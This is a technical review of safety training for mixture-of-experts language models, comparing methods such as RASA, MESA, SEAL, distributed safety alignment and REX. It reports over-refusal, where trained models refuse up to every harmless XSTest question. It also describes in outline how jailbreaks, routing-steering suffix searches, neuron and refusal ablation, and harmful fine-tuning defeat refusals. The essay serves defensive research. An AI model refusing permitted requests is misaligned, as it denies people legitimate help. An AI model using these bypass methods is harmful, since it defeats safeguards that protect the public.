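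## Mixture-of-experts models: when training changes the route and not the expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can send a harmful request past the experts that would have refused it. Liang and colleagues observed a shortcut in which training redirects harmful requests to experts that already refuse and leaves the unsafe experts unchanged.

### Two experts and a router

Suppose a layer has two experts, each of which contributes one number to the model's score for refusing a harmful request. Expert A is safe and contributes *a* = 4. Expert B is unsafe and contributes *b* = −4. The router gives A a weight *g* between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest:

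$$y = g\,a + (1-g)\,b, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}, \qquad L = -\log P.$$

If *g* is 0.5, the experts cancel out, the model refuses half the time, and the loss is 0.69. The gradient for B is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1-P)(1-g).$$

As the router moves *g* from 0.5 to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.02 even if neither expert changes. The factor (1 − *g*) falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and (1 − *P*) falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, so B's gradient becomes about 1,300 times smaller. B still favours complying as strongly as before, and more training on the same requests will hardly change it.

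Changing the router is also the quickest way to lower the loss in this example. If the router computes *g* from a score *r* in the same way that the model computes *P* from *y*, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = -(1-P)(a-b)\,g(1-g).$$

At the start, this gradient has a size of 1, compared with 0.25 for each expert. If small gradient steps change all three numbers together, the model reaches a refusal rate of 95% when *g* is about 0.81, *a* is 4.6 and *b* is −3.7. The model would then refuse 2.4% of requests that reached B alone, up from 1.8% before training.

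In a real layer, an expert that drops out of the router's top few gets no gradient. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on these layers, reports that the imbalance between experts reinforces itself, because favoured experts learn faster and the router then chooses them even more.

Training can change the routing quickly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a reinforcement learning run in which the router was free to change. In one layer, the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. The developers then froze the router, which kept the load stable while benchmark scores rose normally. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), however, reports that freezing the router did not make training satisfactorily stable.

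### Where researchers first saw the shortcut

The shortcut first appeared in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two mixture-of-experts models to forget the dangerous knowledge that the WMDP questions test. As the loss fell, the routers selected fewer of the experts they had originally used for these questions.

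In one comparison, the team trained only the routers of a Qwen model, leaving its experts unchanged. The model's accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 42% to 25%, the level of guessing. Its accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 60% to 30%, so the new routes had damaged the model much more widely than intended.

Freezing the routers did not stop the choice of experts from shifting either, because training that changes an expert also changes the activations that routers in later layers receive. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift on material the model was supposed to remember. Its score is the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning, divided by the number chosen at either time, so identical choices would score 1. The score was 0.43 after ordinary unlearning and only 0.57 when the routers' weights were frozen.

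They also forced unlearned models to use the original experts for questions the models seemed to have forgotten. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge had survived in experts that the router now avoided.

Routing also matters when fine-tuning removes safety. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, fine-tuned safe models and found that harmful requests drifted to different experts, even when the training data were harmless. Models whose routing drifted further also gave more harmful answers. Drift and harmful answers both increase during training, so this correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the harmful answers.

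An intervention provides better evidence. The team fine-tuned OLMoE, a small open-weight model, on data that included 500 harmful examples, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 62%. When the team added a penalty for moving harmful requests away from their original routes, the rate was only 5%. Because routes depend on activations, the penalty probably also kept the activations closer to their original values, so preserving the routes may not explain the whole difference.

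### A few experts with a large effect

*SAFEX* (2025) suggests that a model's refusals can depend on very few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, the researchers found 12 (0.2%) that the router often chose for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreaks. They then prevented the router from choosing those 12.

The model's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 71.6%, so the 22% in the paper's summary means 22 percentage points, or a little under a quarter of the model's refusals. In three other models, disabling between two and five experts lowered their refusal rates by about 20 to 22 points.

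The choice of experts mattered, since disabling 15 that the researchers had selected without repeated sampling lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points. But Qwen still refused more than two-thirds of harmful requests with the 12 experts disabled, so most of its refusals did not depend on them.

### Training the experts that jailbreaks use

Liang and colleagues designed a method called RASA to train the unsafe experts directly. It starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim, one a plain request that the model refuses and the other a jailbreak that succeeds. The team rechecks the answers in every round of training and discards any pair that no longer fits this pattern.

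RASA then compares how often the router uses each expert on the two kinds of prompt. For expert *e* in layer *l*, the difference is

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{successful jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused plain request}).$$

If the router sends 30% of the tokens in jailbreaks and 10% of those in plain requests to an expert, the difference for that expert is 0.2. Liang and colleagues call the experts with the largest differences safety-critical and select about 10% to 15% of all experts.

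RASA's definition of a safety-critical expert is unusual because it depends only on how often the expert runs. Normally, a part is called safety-critical if changing or removing it affects safe behaviour much more than doing the same to a random part. *SAFEX* also selects experts by activity, but the two papers use the same term for nearly opposite groups. *SAFEX* disables the experts that the router uses especially often when the model refuses, whereas RASA selects those it uses especially often when a jailbreak succeeds.

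How often a router uses an expert can also be a poor guide to what the expert does. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the difference in an expert's usage between harmful and harmless prompts poorly predicts which directions will steer refusals effectively.

Each of RASA's three rounds has two phases. In the expert phase, the router and all the other experts stay frozen while the selected experts learn to refuse the jailbreaks. Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording, so that the experts don't just memorise one reply. In the router phase, the experts stay frozen and the router learns to send jailbreaks along routes like those of the plain requests. The loss for this phase is

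$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \sum_e p_{l,e}\,\log\frac{p_{l,e}}{q_{l,e}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of layers, and *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the router gives each expert on plain requests and on jailbreaks. If a layer has two experts, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 on plain requests and 0.9 and 0.1 on jailbreaks, it adds about 0.51 to the sum. A layer adds zero when its probabilities are the same for both kinds of request.

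Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the router phase. First, RASA never finds every unsafe expert, so a new jailbreak could reach one it missed. Second, training experts to refuse changes the activations that later routers receive, and those routers can then send harmless requests to the experts trained to refuse. The evidence for the second reason is mixed. Without the router phase, over-refusal rose by 10 to 12 points in two of six runs but changed by at most 2 points in the other four.

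Training experts on fixed routes also has a disadvantage. *PR2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that reusing old routes can prevent gradients from reaching experts that later router updates would activate. *Router Drift Control* (2026) reports that route changes alter which experts receive gradients. RASA partly addresses this by reselecting experts each round.

### Putting the old routes back

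If full-parameter training produces refusals mainly by changing a model's routes, then restoring the old routes should bring back the harmful answers. Liang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. They recorded which experts the original model used to process each jailbreak prompt, then forced the trained models to use the same experts for that prompt. Once an answer began, the trained models' own routers selected the experts.

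The table gives harmlessness, the share of answers that the judge considered harmless.

| Jailbreak type | Original model | Full-parameter training | Full-parameter training, old routes | RASA | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Full-parameter training lost 0.38 to 0.46 when the old routes returned, while RASA lost at most 0.06. Full-parameter training also lost about 0.4 in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. Liang and colleagues conclude that full-parameter training, unlike RASA, depends on the shortcut.

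Even under the old routes, however, the fully trained models were still safer than the original. On FlipAttack, training had raised harmlessness by 0.52, and 0.14 of that gain (about 27%) remained under the old routes. The share that remained was 49% for DeepInception and 41% for Persuasion. Liang and colleagues accept that full-parameter training repaired some experts, though not enough.

The two-expert example behaves similarly. If *g* returns to 0.5 after training, the refusal rate falls from 95% to about 60%, compared with 50% before training. About 23% of the gain remains because both experts became slightly safer while the router was changing.

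These percentages don't measure repair precisely. The trained models still used their own routes while generating responses, so some of the remaining gain may come from new routes rather than safer experts. The test could also underestimate repair. Full-parameter training adjusts the experts to work together under the new routes, so restoring the old ones gives some experts activations they did not receive in training. This could disrupt refusals even if every expert had become safer.

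RASA largely avoids this mismatch because it keeps the routes close to the original ones. On the measure used in RASA's router loss, full-parameter training moved the routes of jailbreaks five to nine times as far as RASA did. RASA's resilience in this test therefore partly follows from its design.

The size of the mismatch effect is unknown, but reinforcement learning engineers take such mismatches seriously. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), for example, describes a way to make training use the same experts the model used when it wrote its answers.

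But changing routes after training doesn't always do damage. When the MiMo developers restored the original router weights after 20 steps of reinforcement learning, benchmark scores stayed the same. In the unlearning experiment by Zhu and colleagues, restoring the old routes even made answers more accurate. Neither experiment tested refusals, and 20 steps may change the experts much less than a full run of safety training.

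If mismatched routes had broken the model, it would tend to write nonsense, which shouldn't count as harmful help. But harmlessness fell by 0.4, so the judge must have considered many of the model's answers harmful. This favours the explanation that training left unsafe experts in place, though a mismatch might disable a newly learned refusal while leaving older abilities intact. Restoring the old routes on harmless questions would help to separate the two explanations. If those answers also got much worse, mismatch would be a likely cause of the lost refusals.

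### A weak version of full-parameter training

The models trained on all their parameters in this comparison were also much worse than anything a developer would release. Liang and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original OLMoE refused 17% of them. After full-parameter training on the three jailbreak types, the rates were about 72%, 100% and 74%. The model that refused every XSTest question also scored about 1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 62% for the original.

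These seem to be the same models as in the routing test, because their harmlessness scores match. Their training data apparently consisted of harmful requests and refusals, which teaches a model that refusing is always right. Developers can reduce this problem by including harmless requests with helpful answers. The experiment therefore shows that full-parameter training can rely heavily on routes, but not how much it would with more balanced data.

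The router also changed less than in the extreme case of the two-expert example, where B's weight fell by about 60%. Full-parameter training reduced the use of the experts that RASA classifies as unsafe by only 15% to 18%, which seems a small change to explain a rise in harmlessness from 0.10 to 1.00. A few tokens may have mattered far more than the rest, or the safe experts may have become strong enough to outweigh the unsafe ones. Liang and colleagues count the second possibility as another form of the shortcut, since the unsafe experts stay unsafe.

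### Whether the selected experts were special

In a model trained with RASA, Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights, and harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. They take this as evidence that the selected experts are necessary for the improvement.

RASA leaves most experts unchanged, so a random set consists mostly of experts that already have their original weights. The comparison confirms that RASA's refusals come from the weights it changed, but it does not establish that those experts had a special role before training.

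The opposite test is more convincing. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model, with its router unchanged, raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74, so the improvement must have come from the experts. The remaining gap suggests that RASA also depends on its changes to the router or to experts that the team did not copy.

But on the jailbreaks used in training, updating random experts worked about as well as updating the selected ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of the shortcut, in which the changed experts disturb the routes. The result could also mean that almost any large group of experts can learn to refuse. A routing-restoration test on these models would help distinguish these explanations.

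The main benefit of choosing experts by activity seems to be fewer wrong refusals. Models with randomly chosen experts refused between 34% and 93% of the harmless XSTest questions, depending on the model and the training data. With RASA's selection, they refused between 9% and 24%.

The selection is also broader than a figure of 10% to 15% suggests. RASA chooses experts separately for each small batch of prompts. Over a whole run on OLMoE, it trained between 234 and 265 of the 1,024 experts, and 86% to 96% of those were in the first four layers. Those layers have 256 experts, so RASA trained at least 200 of them. When Liang and colleagues instead averaged the activity differences over all batches, the highest-scoring experts were spread almost evenly through the network. They explain that the differences vary more from batch to batch in the early layers, which produces more extreme scores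 there. RASA's success on OLMoE may therefore come as much from training most of the early experts as from finding particular unsafe ones.

An attacker who knows about RASA could try to avoid the repaired experts. Liang and colleagues simulated this by using software to search for text that, when added to a harmful request, would send it to other experts and make the model comply. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after full-parameter training and 12% after RASA.

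This is good evidence that RASA withstands one attack aimed at its weak point. The 60% is harder to interpret because, if the software had the same goal against the fully trained model, it was steering requests away from the experts that training had supposedly left unsafe. Its success would then come from some other weakness, not from sending requests back to the experts that the shortcut avoids.

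### Protection that stops at familiar jailbreaks

Even if training repairs an expert, the repair may hold only for inputs like those in the training data. Liang and colleagues used RASA to train models on one type of jailbreak or on all three. The table shows each model's harmlessness and the share of harmless XSTest questions it refused.

| Model and training data | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
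|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 17% |
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 12% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 12% |
| OLMoE, Persuasion | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 24% |
| OLMoE, all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlipAttack | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepInception | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 9% |
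| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Persuasion | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24% |

Every model learned to refuse the type of jailbreak in its training data. Of the 12 scores on other types, six rose and six fell compared with the original model, and only two rose by more than 0.10. These figures don't support the consistent improvements on unfamiliar types that Liang and colleagues report.

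Training on all three types closed these gaps but raised Qwen's over-refusal from 5% to 24%. General abilities were mostly stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the OLMoE model trained on all three types had slightly lower harmlessness scores, between 0.93 and 0.96.

Differences in which experts RASA selected can't fully explain the poor transfer. For any two jailbreak types, the number of experts selected for both was 31% to 38% of the number selected for at least one, compared with about 7% expected by chance. If the two sets are equally large, repairing the experts for one type also repairs about half of those selected for the other. Yet this usually gave almost no protection against the second type. A likely reason is that the repaired experts had learned to refuse only one style of request.

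The results for new topics support this. Liang and colleagues took the OLMoE models trained on a single jailbreak type and tested them on harmful requests from a different collection. Harmlessness was between 0.96 and 1.00 when the requests used the jailbreak style from training, but between 0.18 and 0.55 when they used an unfamiliar one. The models had learned to refuse new topics in a known style much better than requests in a new style.

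Full-parameter training seemed to transfer much better. On OLMoE, harmlessness on unfamiliar jailbreak types was at least 0.94 wherever the published figures allow a comparison. But those models also refused most harmless questions, so the high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to detect new jailbreaks.

RASA has a similar gap in multi-turn conversations. OLMoE trained with RASA on single prompts scored only 0.20 for harmlessness against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns. Training on whole conversations raised the score to between 0.45 and 0.55, so about half the attacks still worked. Liang and colleagues could not determine whether the remaining attacks avoided the repaired experts or those experts still failed to refuse after a long conversation.

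## How much to train: all parts, selected parts or parts that always run

RASA trains the experts that successful jailbreaks use, and it mostly protects against only the styles of jailbreak in its training data. Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2026. One method spreads safety over more experts but leaves out the rarely used ones, while another trains only the experts that process every token. A method for dense models teaches them to refuse without the neurons they used to rely on for refusal. Developers can also move dangerous knowledge into separate experts and delete those experts, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to withhold.

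### Spreading safety over the busier experts

Sun and colleagues found that safety is concentrated in few experts and that harmful requests activate a much narrower set of experts than ordinary requests do. Training every expert would spread safety more widely, but it could overwrite the experts' knowledge of other subjects. MESA searches for the experts that can be trained to refuse with the least damage.

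The team first fine-tuned different groups of experts separately. Training the experts that harmful requests already activated most often did little damage, but it didn't improve safety much more than training other groups. Training experts that harmful requests rarely activate damaged general abilities, which the team attributes to the large changes in routing this required. Training experts that ordinary requests rarely activate also did a lot of damage. The team concluded that the best experts to train are those that activate fairly often, but not the most often.

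MESA expresses this as a cost for each expert:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}.$$

Here *f* is the expert's rank by use on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used. The constant *α* keeps the formula from ruling out the most used experts. With *α* = 10, the value used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the penalty is lowest at a rank of about 27. It is about twice as high for the most used expert, about 20 times as high at rank 90, and about 1,800 times as high at rank 99.

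Simply choosing the cheapest experts would ignore how the router already distributes its work. MESA therefore uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one distribution to another as cheaply as possible. The quantity here is responsibility for safety. MESA looks for the shares *π* that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \epsilon \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{P_i},$$

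where *P* is how often the original model uses each expert. The first sum is the total cost, the second grows as the shares depart from the original usage, and *ε* sets the balance between them. If the shares only have to add up to one, the solution is

$$\pi_i \propto P_i\, e^{-C_i/\epsilon}.$$

Suppose three experts handle 60%, 30% and 10% of the tokens, their costs are 2, 1 and 20, and *ε* is 1. Their shares of responsibility are then about 42%, 58% and almost zero, so the second expert has a larger share than the first despite handling half as many tokens. The full calculation also requires each row and column of a grid of shares to add up to a fixed total. A standard algorithm does this by rescaling the rows and columns in turn.

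MESA trains the experts with the largest shares, which are the top 15% of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It trains the router at the same time. For a harmful request, the router's target comes from the same kind of calculation. For an ordinary request, MESA sets the cost to zero, so the target is the original routing.

The theoretical case for sparing rare experts depends on an assumption about curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Sun and colleagues show that changing an expert's weights by Δ*θ* raises the loss on general tasks by at most

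$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\, p\,\Lambda,$$

where *p* is how often the expert runs and Λ is its curvature. If curvature were the same for all experts, rare ones would be the safest to change, because they affect so few tokens. The team instead assumes that curvature grows in proportion to *p*^−γ, with γ greater than 1. Consider an expert that runs 1% as often as another. If γ is 2, the limit on the damage is 100 times higher for the rare expert, but if γ is 0.5, it is ten times lower.

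The team justifies the assumption by arguing that rare experts get too little training data to settle into a flat region of the loss. That is plausible, but they don't report a measurement of γ, and the damage can be low even when its upper limit is high. Their fine-tuning of separate groups is better evidence. The assumption may not matter much to the method, because the transport step multiplies by *P* and so tends to give rare experts small shares whatever their cost. When the team tried a cost that rose only linearly with rank, Qwen's scores on two mathematics tests fell by half a point or less, though two coding scores fell by about 2 and 5 points.

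The table compares MESA with two ways of training all the parameters. WildJailbreak and Strata are collections of jailbreaks, and their figures are percentages of safe answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
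| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.40 | 70.50 | 55.95 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, supervised | 77.70 | 92.00 | 16.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GRPO | 44.10 | 64.00 | 59.06 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA | 90.90 | 95.00 | 66.11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.30 | 88.00 | 96.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, supervised | 95.00 | 88.50 | 65.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO | 94.40 | 96.00 | 96.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MESA | 97.65 | 99.00 | 96.44 |

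The paper's introduction gives 90.90 as MESA's score on Strata, but its results list that figure under WildJailbreak. The introduction seems to be wrong, since the scores it quotes for competing methods also match the WildJailbreak column.

On DeepSeek, supervised training cut the mathematics score from 55.95 to 16.15, while MESA raised it to 66.11. The two runs differ in more than which parameters were trained, so this gap is weaker evidence against training every parameter than it appears. The supervised model also learned to imitate 15,000 general answers that lacked reasoning traces, which could lower its mathematics score regardless of which weights were trained. According to its published loss, MESA imitates only the safety examples and uses the general ones to keep the routing stable.

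GRPO on Qwen shows that training all the parameters need not ruin a model. It came within about 3 points of MESA on both jailbreak collections, equalled it in mathematics and beat it by nearly 7 points on a coding test. On DeepSeek, however, GRPO hardly improved safety. Small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because MESA, with its chosen settings for DeepSeek, scored 90.90 on WildJailbreak in this comparison and 96.90 in another of the team's experiments.

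Choosing the right experts also explains only part of MESA's success. Training only the selected experts, rather than all of them, raised the GSM8K score from 8.33 to 51.48 on DeepSeek, but only from 31.23 to 36.69 on Qwen. Training the router as well brought Qwen's score to 49.20, and the complete method, with its targets for the router, brought it to 96.44. On Qwen, keeping ordinary requests on their original routes seems to have protected general abilities much more than leaving some experts untrained did.

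Sun and colleagues also tested an attack that searches, token by token, for routing changes that make the model comply. It never succeeded against the DeepSeek models trained with MESA or full supervised training, but it succeeded 22.73% of the time after GRPO. At least on this test, spreading safety over selected experts was no better than supervised training of the whole model. The resistance of the fully supervised model is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' evidence that full-parameter training relies on new routes, although the models, training data and attacks were all different.

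### Training what every token passes through

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains the shared experts instead of selected routed ones. Shared experts process every token, so a prompt can't bypass them.

The team looked for safety neurons, which they define as neurons whose activity differs unusually strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. In the four models they studied, these neurons were 63% to 89% as common in shared experts as in routed ones, so the reason to train shared experts is that they always run, not that safety was already concentrated there.

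SEAL freezes the original model and uses DPO to train LoRA additions to the shared experts. The training data are 41,251 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair safer than the other. The additions contain between 0.06% and 0.25% as many parameters as the model, but once merged, they can change nearly all of the shared experts' weights. Going by the dimensions in the paper, those weights make up about 5.8% of Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.4% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

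The table gives attack success rates before and after SEAL. In the third column, an attacker first fine-tuned the model on 300 harmful examples. In the last column, the attacker switched off safety neurons in the routed experts and then made plain harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful fine-tuning | Routed neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
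| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

SEAL made the models much safer on plain harmful requests and lowered their average score on five general tests by at most 0.7 points. It also made DeepSeek and GLM much harder to attack through their routed experts, which it had not trained. Jailbreaks still worked between 24% and 58% of the time. A shared expert processes every jailbreak, but it can help the model refuse only if it detects the harm.

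Meng and colleagues tested whether the location of the training matters by running the same training on the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE that scored highest for safety activity. Training three of these experts updated about as many parameters as training the shared experts, and training ten updated four to five times as many. The comparison uses SEAL++, a variant that penalizes changes to the shared experts' existing safety neurons.

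| Experts trained | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests, neurons removed from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% | 26.3% |
| Three routed | 22.2% | 66.0% | 25.9% |
| Ten routed | 18.8% | 63.7% | 27.0% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 61.8% | 4.8% |

Training the shared experts clearly gave more protection than training the same number of parameters in the routed experts. The result held when KTO replaced DPO as the training method, with attack success at 11.7% for shared experts and 24.6% for routed ones. Training both kinds worked best on plain requests, but training only the shared experts protected better against jailbreaks.

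Meng and colleagues conclude that training the shared experts is necessary and sufficient. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one model and jailbreaks still succeeded more than half the time. A few routed experts process only some of the tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the trained experts processed most of them. RASA, for example, trained about a quarter of OLMoE's experts. The attention blocks also process every token, and the team didn't test whether training those would work as well, so any part that always runs may have the same advantage.

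The paper's explanation is that routed experts receive a weaker gradient during training. However, the appendix it cites for this reports the reward margin, not gradients. The reward margin shows how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. It ended at 5.3 for the shared experts and 3.3 for the three routed experts. This confirms that the routed experts learned the preferences less well, but it doesn't explain why.

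A low margin isn't a sign of a weak gradient in any case. If *m* is the margin inside the DPO loss, each example's gradient contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is about 0.005 when *m* is 5.3 and 0.036 when *m* is 3.3. Late in training, examples with the lower margin would therefore produce gradients about seven times larger, other things being equal. Routed experts might still have weaker gradients because they run on fewer tokens, but the team would need to measure them to show this.

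SEAL's most serious weakness appeared in Qwen3.5. After SEAL, switching off safety neurons in the routed experts raised attack success on plain requests to 13.2%, compared with 5.9% in the original model. With jailbreaks added, the figures were 49.1% and 38.2%. Each shared expert in this model has only 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE, and Meng and colleagues suspect that most of the model's safety is in its routed experts. Training the shared experts, which always run, may have altered activations that the routed experts' refusals depended on. SEAL also can't help models without shared experts, such as Mixtral.

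### Refusing without the main refusal neurons

A part that always runs does not protect a model from someone who has the weights and can switch that part off. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make dense models keep refusing after such damage. Their method, distributed safety alignment, trains a model to refuse while its most important refusal neurons are disabled.

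It first scores every neuron in the feed-forward blocks. If *a* is a neuron's activation and *L* is the loss on a refusal, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right)\right].$$

The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation became zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6, because switching it off would make the refusal less likely. If the gradient is +0.3, the neuron makes the refusal less likely and scores zero. The score that Wei and colleagues used for weights doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can also pick out weights that make refusal less likely.

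The method then switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training. For each token, it also switches off a random 15% of the others and scales up the rest to compensate. With these neurons off, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The method switches all the neurons back on when training ends. Training can change all the feed-forward weights, which make up about 75% of the model's parameters in the one run with a reported figure.

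Without the random part, refusals might simply come to depend on another small group of neurons. Suppose neuron *j* adds *c* points to the model's score for refusing. If each neuron drops out with probability *p*, the variance of that score is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

With *p* at 0.15, a refusal score of 10 from a single neuron has a variance of about 18. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the variance is about 0.18. High variance in the refusal score raises the average loss, so training favours spreading the score over many neurons.

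To test this, Xie and colleagues attacked each model by finding and removing about 3,700 of its most important safety neurons. The table gives attack success rates before and after the removal.

| Model | Original | Standard RLHF safety training | Distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.2% → 79.2% | 1.6% → 55.9% | 0.3% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5% → 89.1% | 0% → 78.3% | 0% → 2.9% |
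| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.6% → 86.3% | 0% → 81.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% → 56.2% | 0.6% → 7.0% | 0% → 2.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.3% → 87.2% | 0.3% → 40.9% | 0% → 1.0% |

The models trained in the two ways look almost equally safe until someone damages them. Over-refusal on harmless XSTest questions rose only slightly, from 4.0% to 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 3.2% to 3.6% in Llama.

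Ordinary fine-tuning, without masking the important neurons, accounts for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model without masking or dropout, or with only one of the two, lowered attack success after the removal from 89.1% to between 6.7% and 12.1%. The complete method lowered it further, but by a smaller amount. The number of masked neurons also matters. With only 1,000 masked, the attack never succeeded, but the model answered just 32.5% of harmless requests.

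In another experiment, the attacker repeatedly found and removed the neurons that currently mattered most. The attacker had to remove 183 neurons from the original Qwen model to damage its refusals by a set amount, and 8,004 from the newly trained one. The second number is close to the 8,000 neurons masked during training, so the attacker may have removed mostly neurons that the model had already been trained to work without. If so, the 44-fold difference exaggerates how widely the refusals had spread. More reassuringly, in a separate test the attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time even after 10,191 neurons had been removed.

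Distributed safety alignment barely reduced Qwen's vulnerability to refusal ablation, an attack that suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time against the original model and 92.3% after alignment. In Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate fell from 42.5% to 5.4%. Many neurons in Qwen were probably feeding the same signal, so removing it disabled them all. The attacks tested did not include harmful fine-tuning.

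### Deleting the dangerous knowledge

All these methods leave the model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to remove it from mixture-of-experts models. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before public release. The developer can keep the complete version for authorised researchers.

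REX finds the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies these to make the new experts, then scales down the originals' weights. If the originals kept their full weights, they would compete with their copies for hazardous text, but setting those weights to zero would severely damage general abilities.

During training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and the routers. General text changes only the original experts and the routers, and the model must process it without the new experts. Because the original experts get no more training on hazardous material, they gradually lose their knowledge of it. Additional penalties train the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep general text away from them.

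After deleting the new experts, REX lightly applies RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to the rest of the model. This is necessary because the original experts retain some hazardous knowledge. The attention blocks and shared experts are also frozen while REX moves the knowledge, so any stored in them remains.

Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then trained the model on a further 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning data. Such training often brings back knowledge that unlearning has hidden.

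| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would score 25%. RMU left about a third of the original model's lead over guessing before fine-tuning and 92% of it afterwards. REX left 13% before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards.

The second comparison may not apply to what users do after release. In the REX procedure, the developer puts the removable experts back before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. These experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have them, so more of that knowledge could end up in the remaining weights. If the figures come from the full procedure, as the paper's description suggests, they show that a developer can continue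 training safely but leave open whether an outsider could restore the knowledge. An outsider could also train directly on biology texts.

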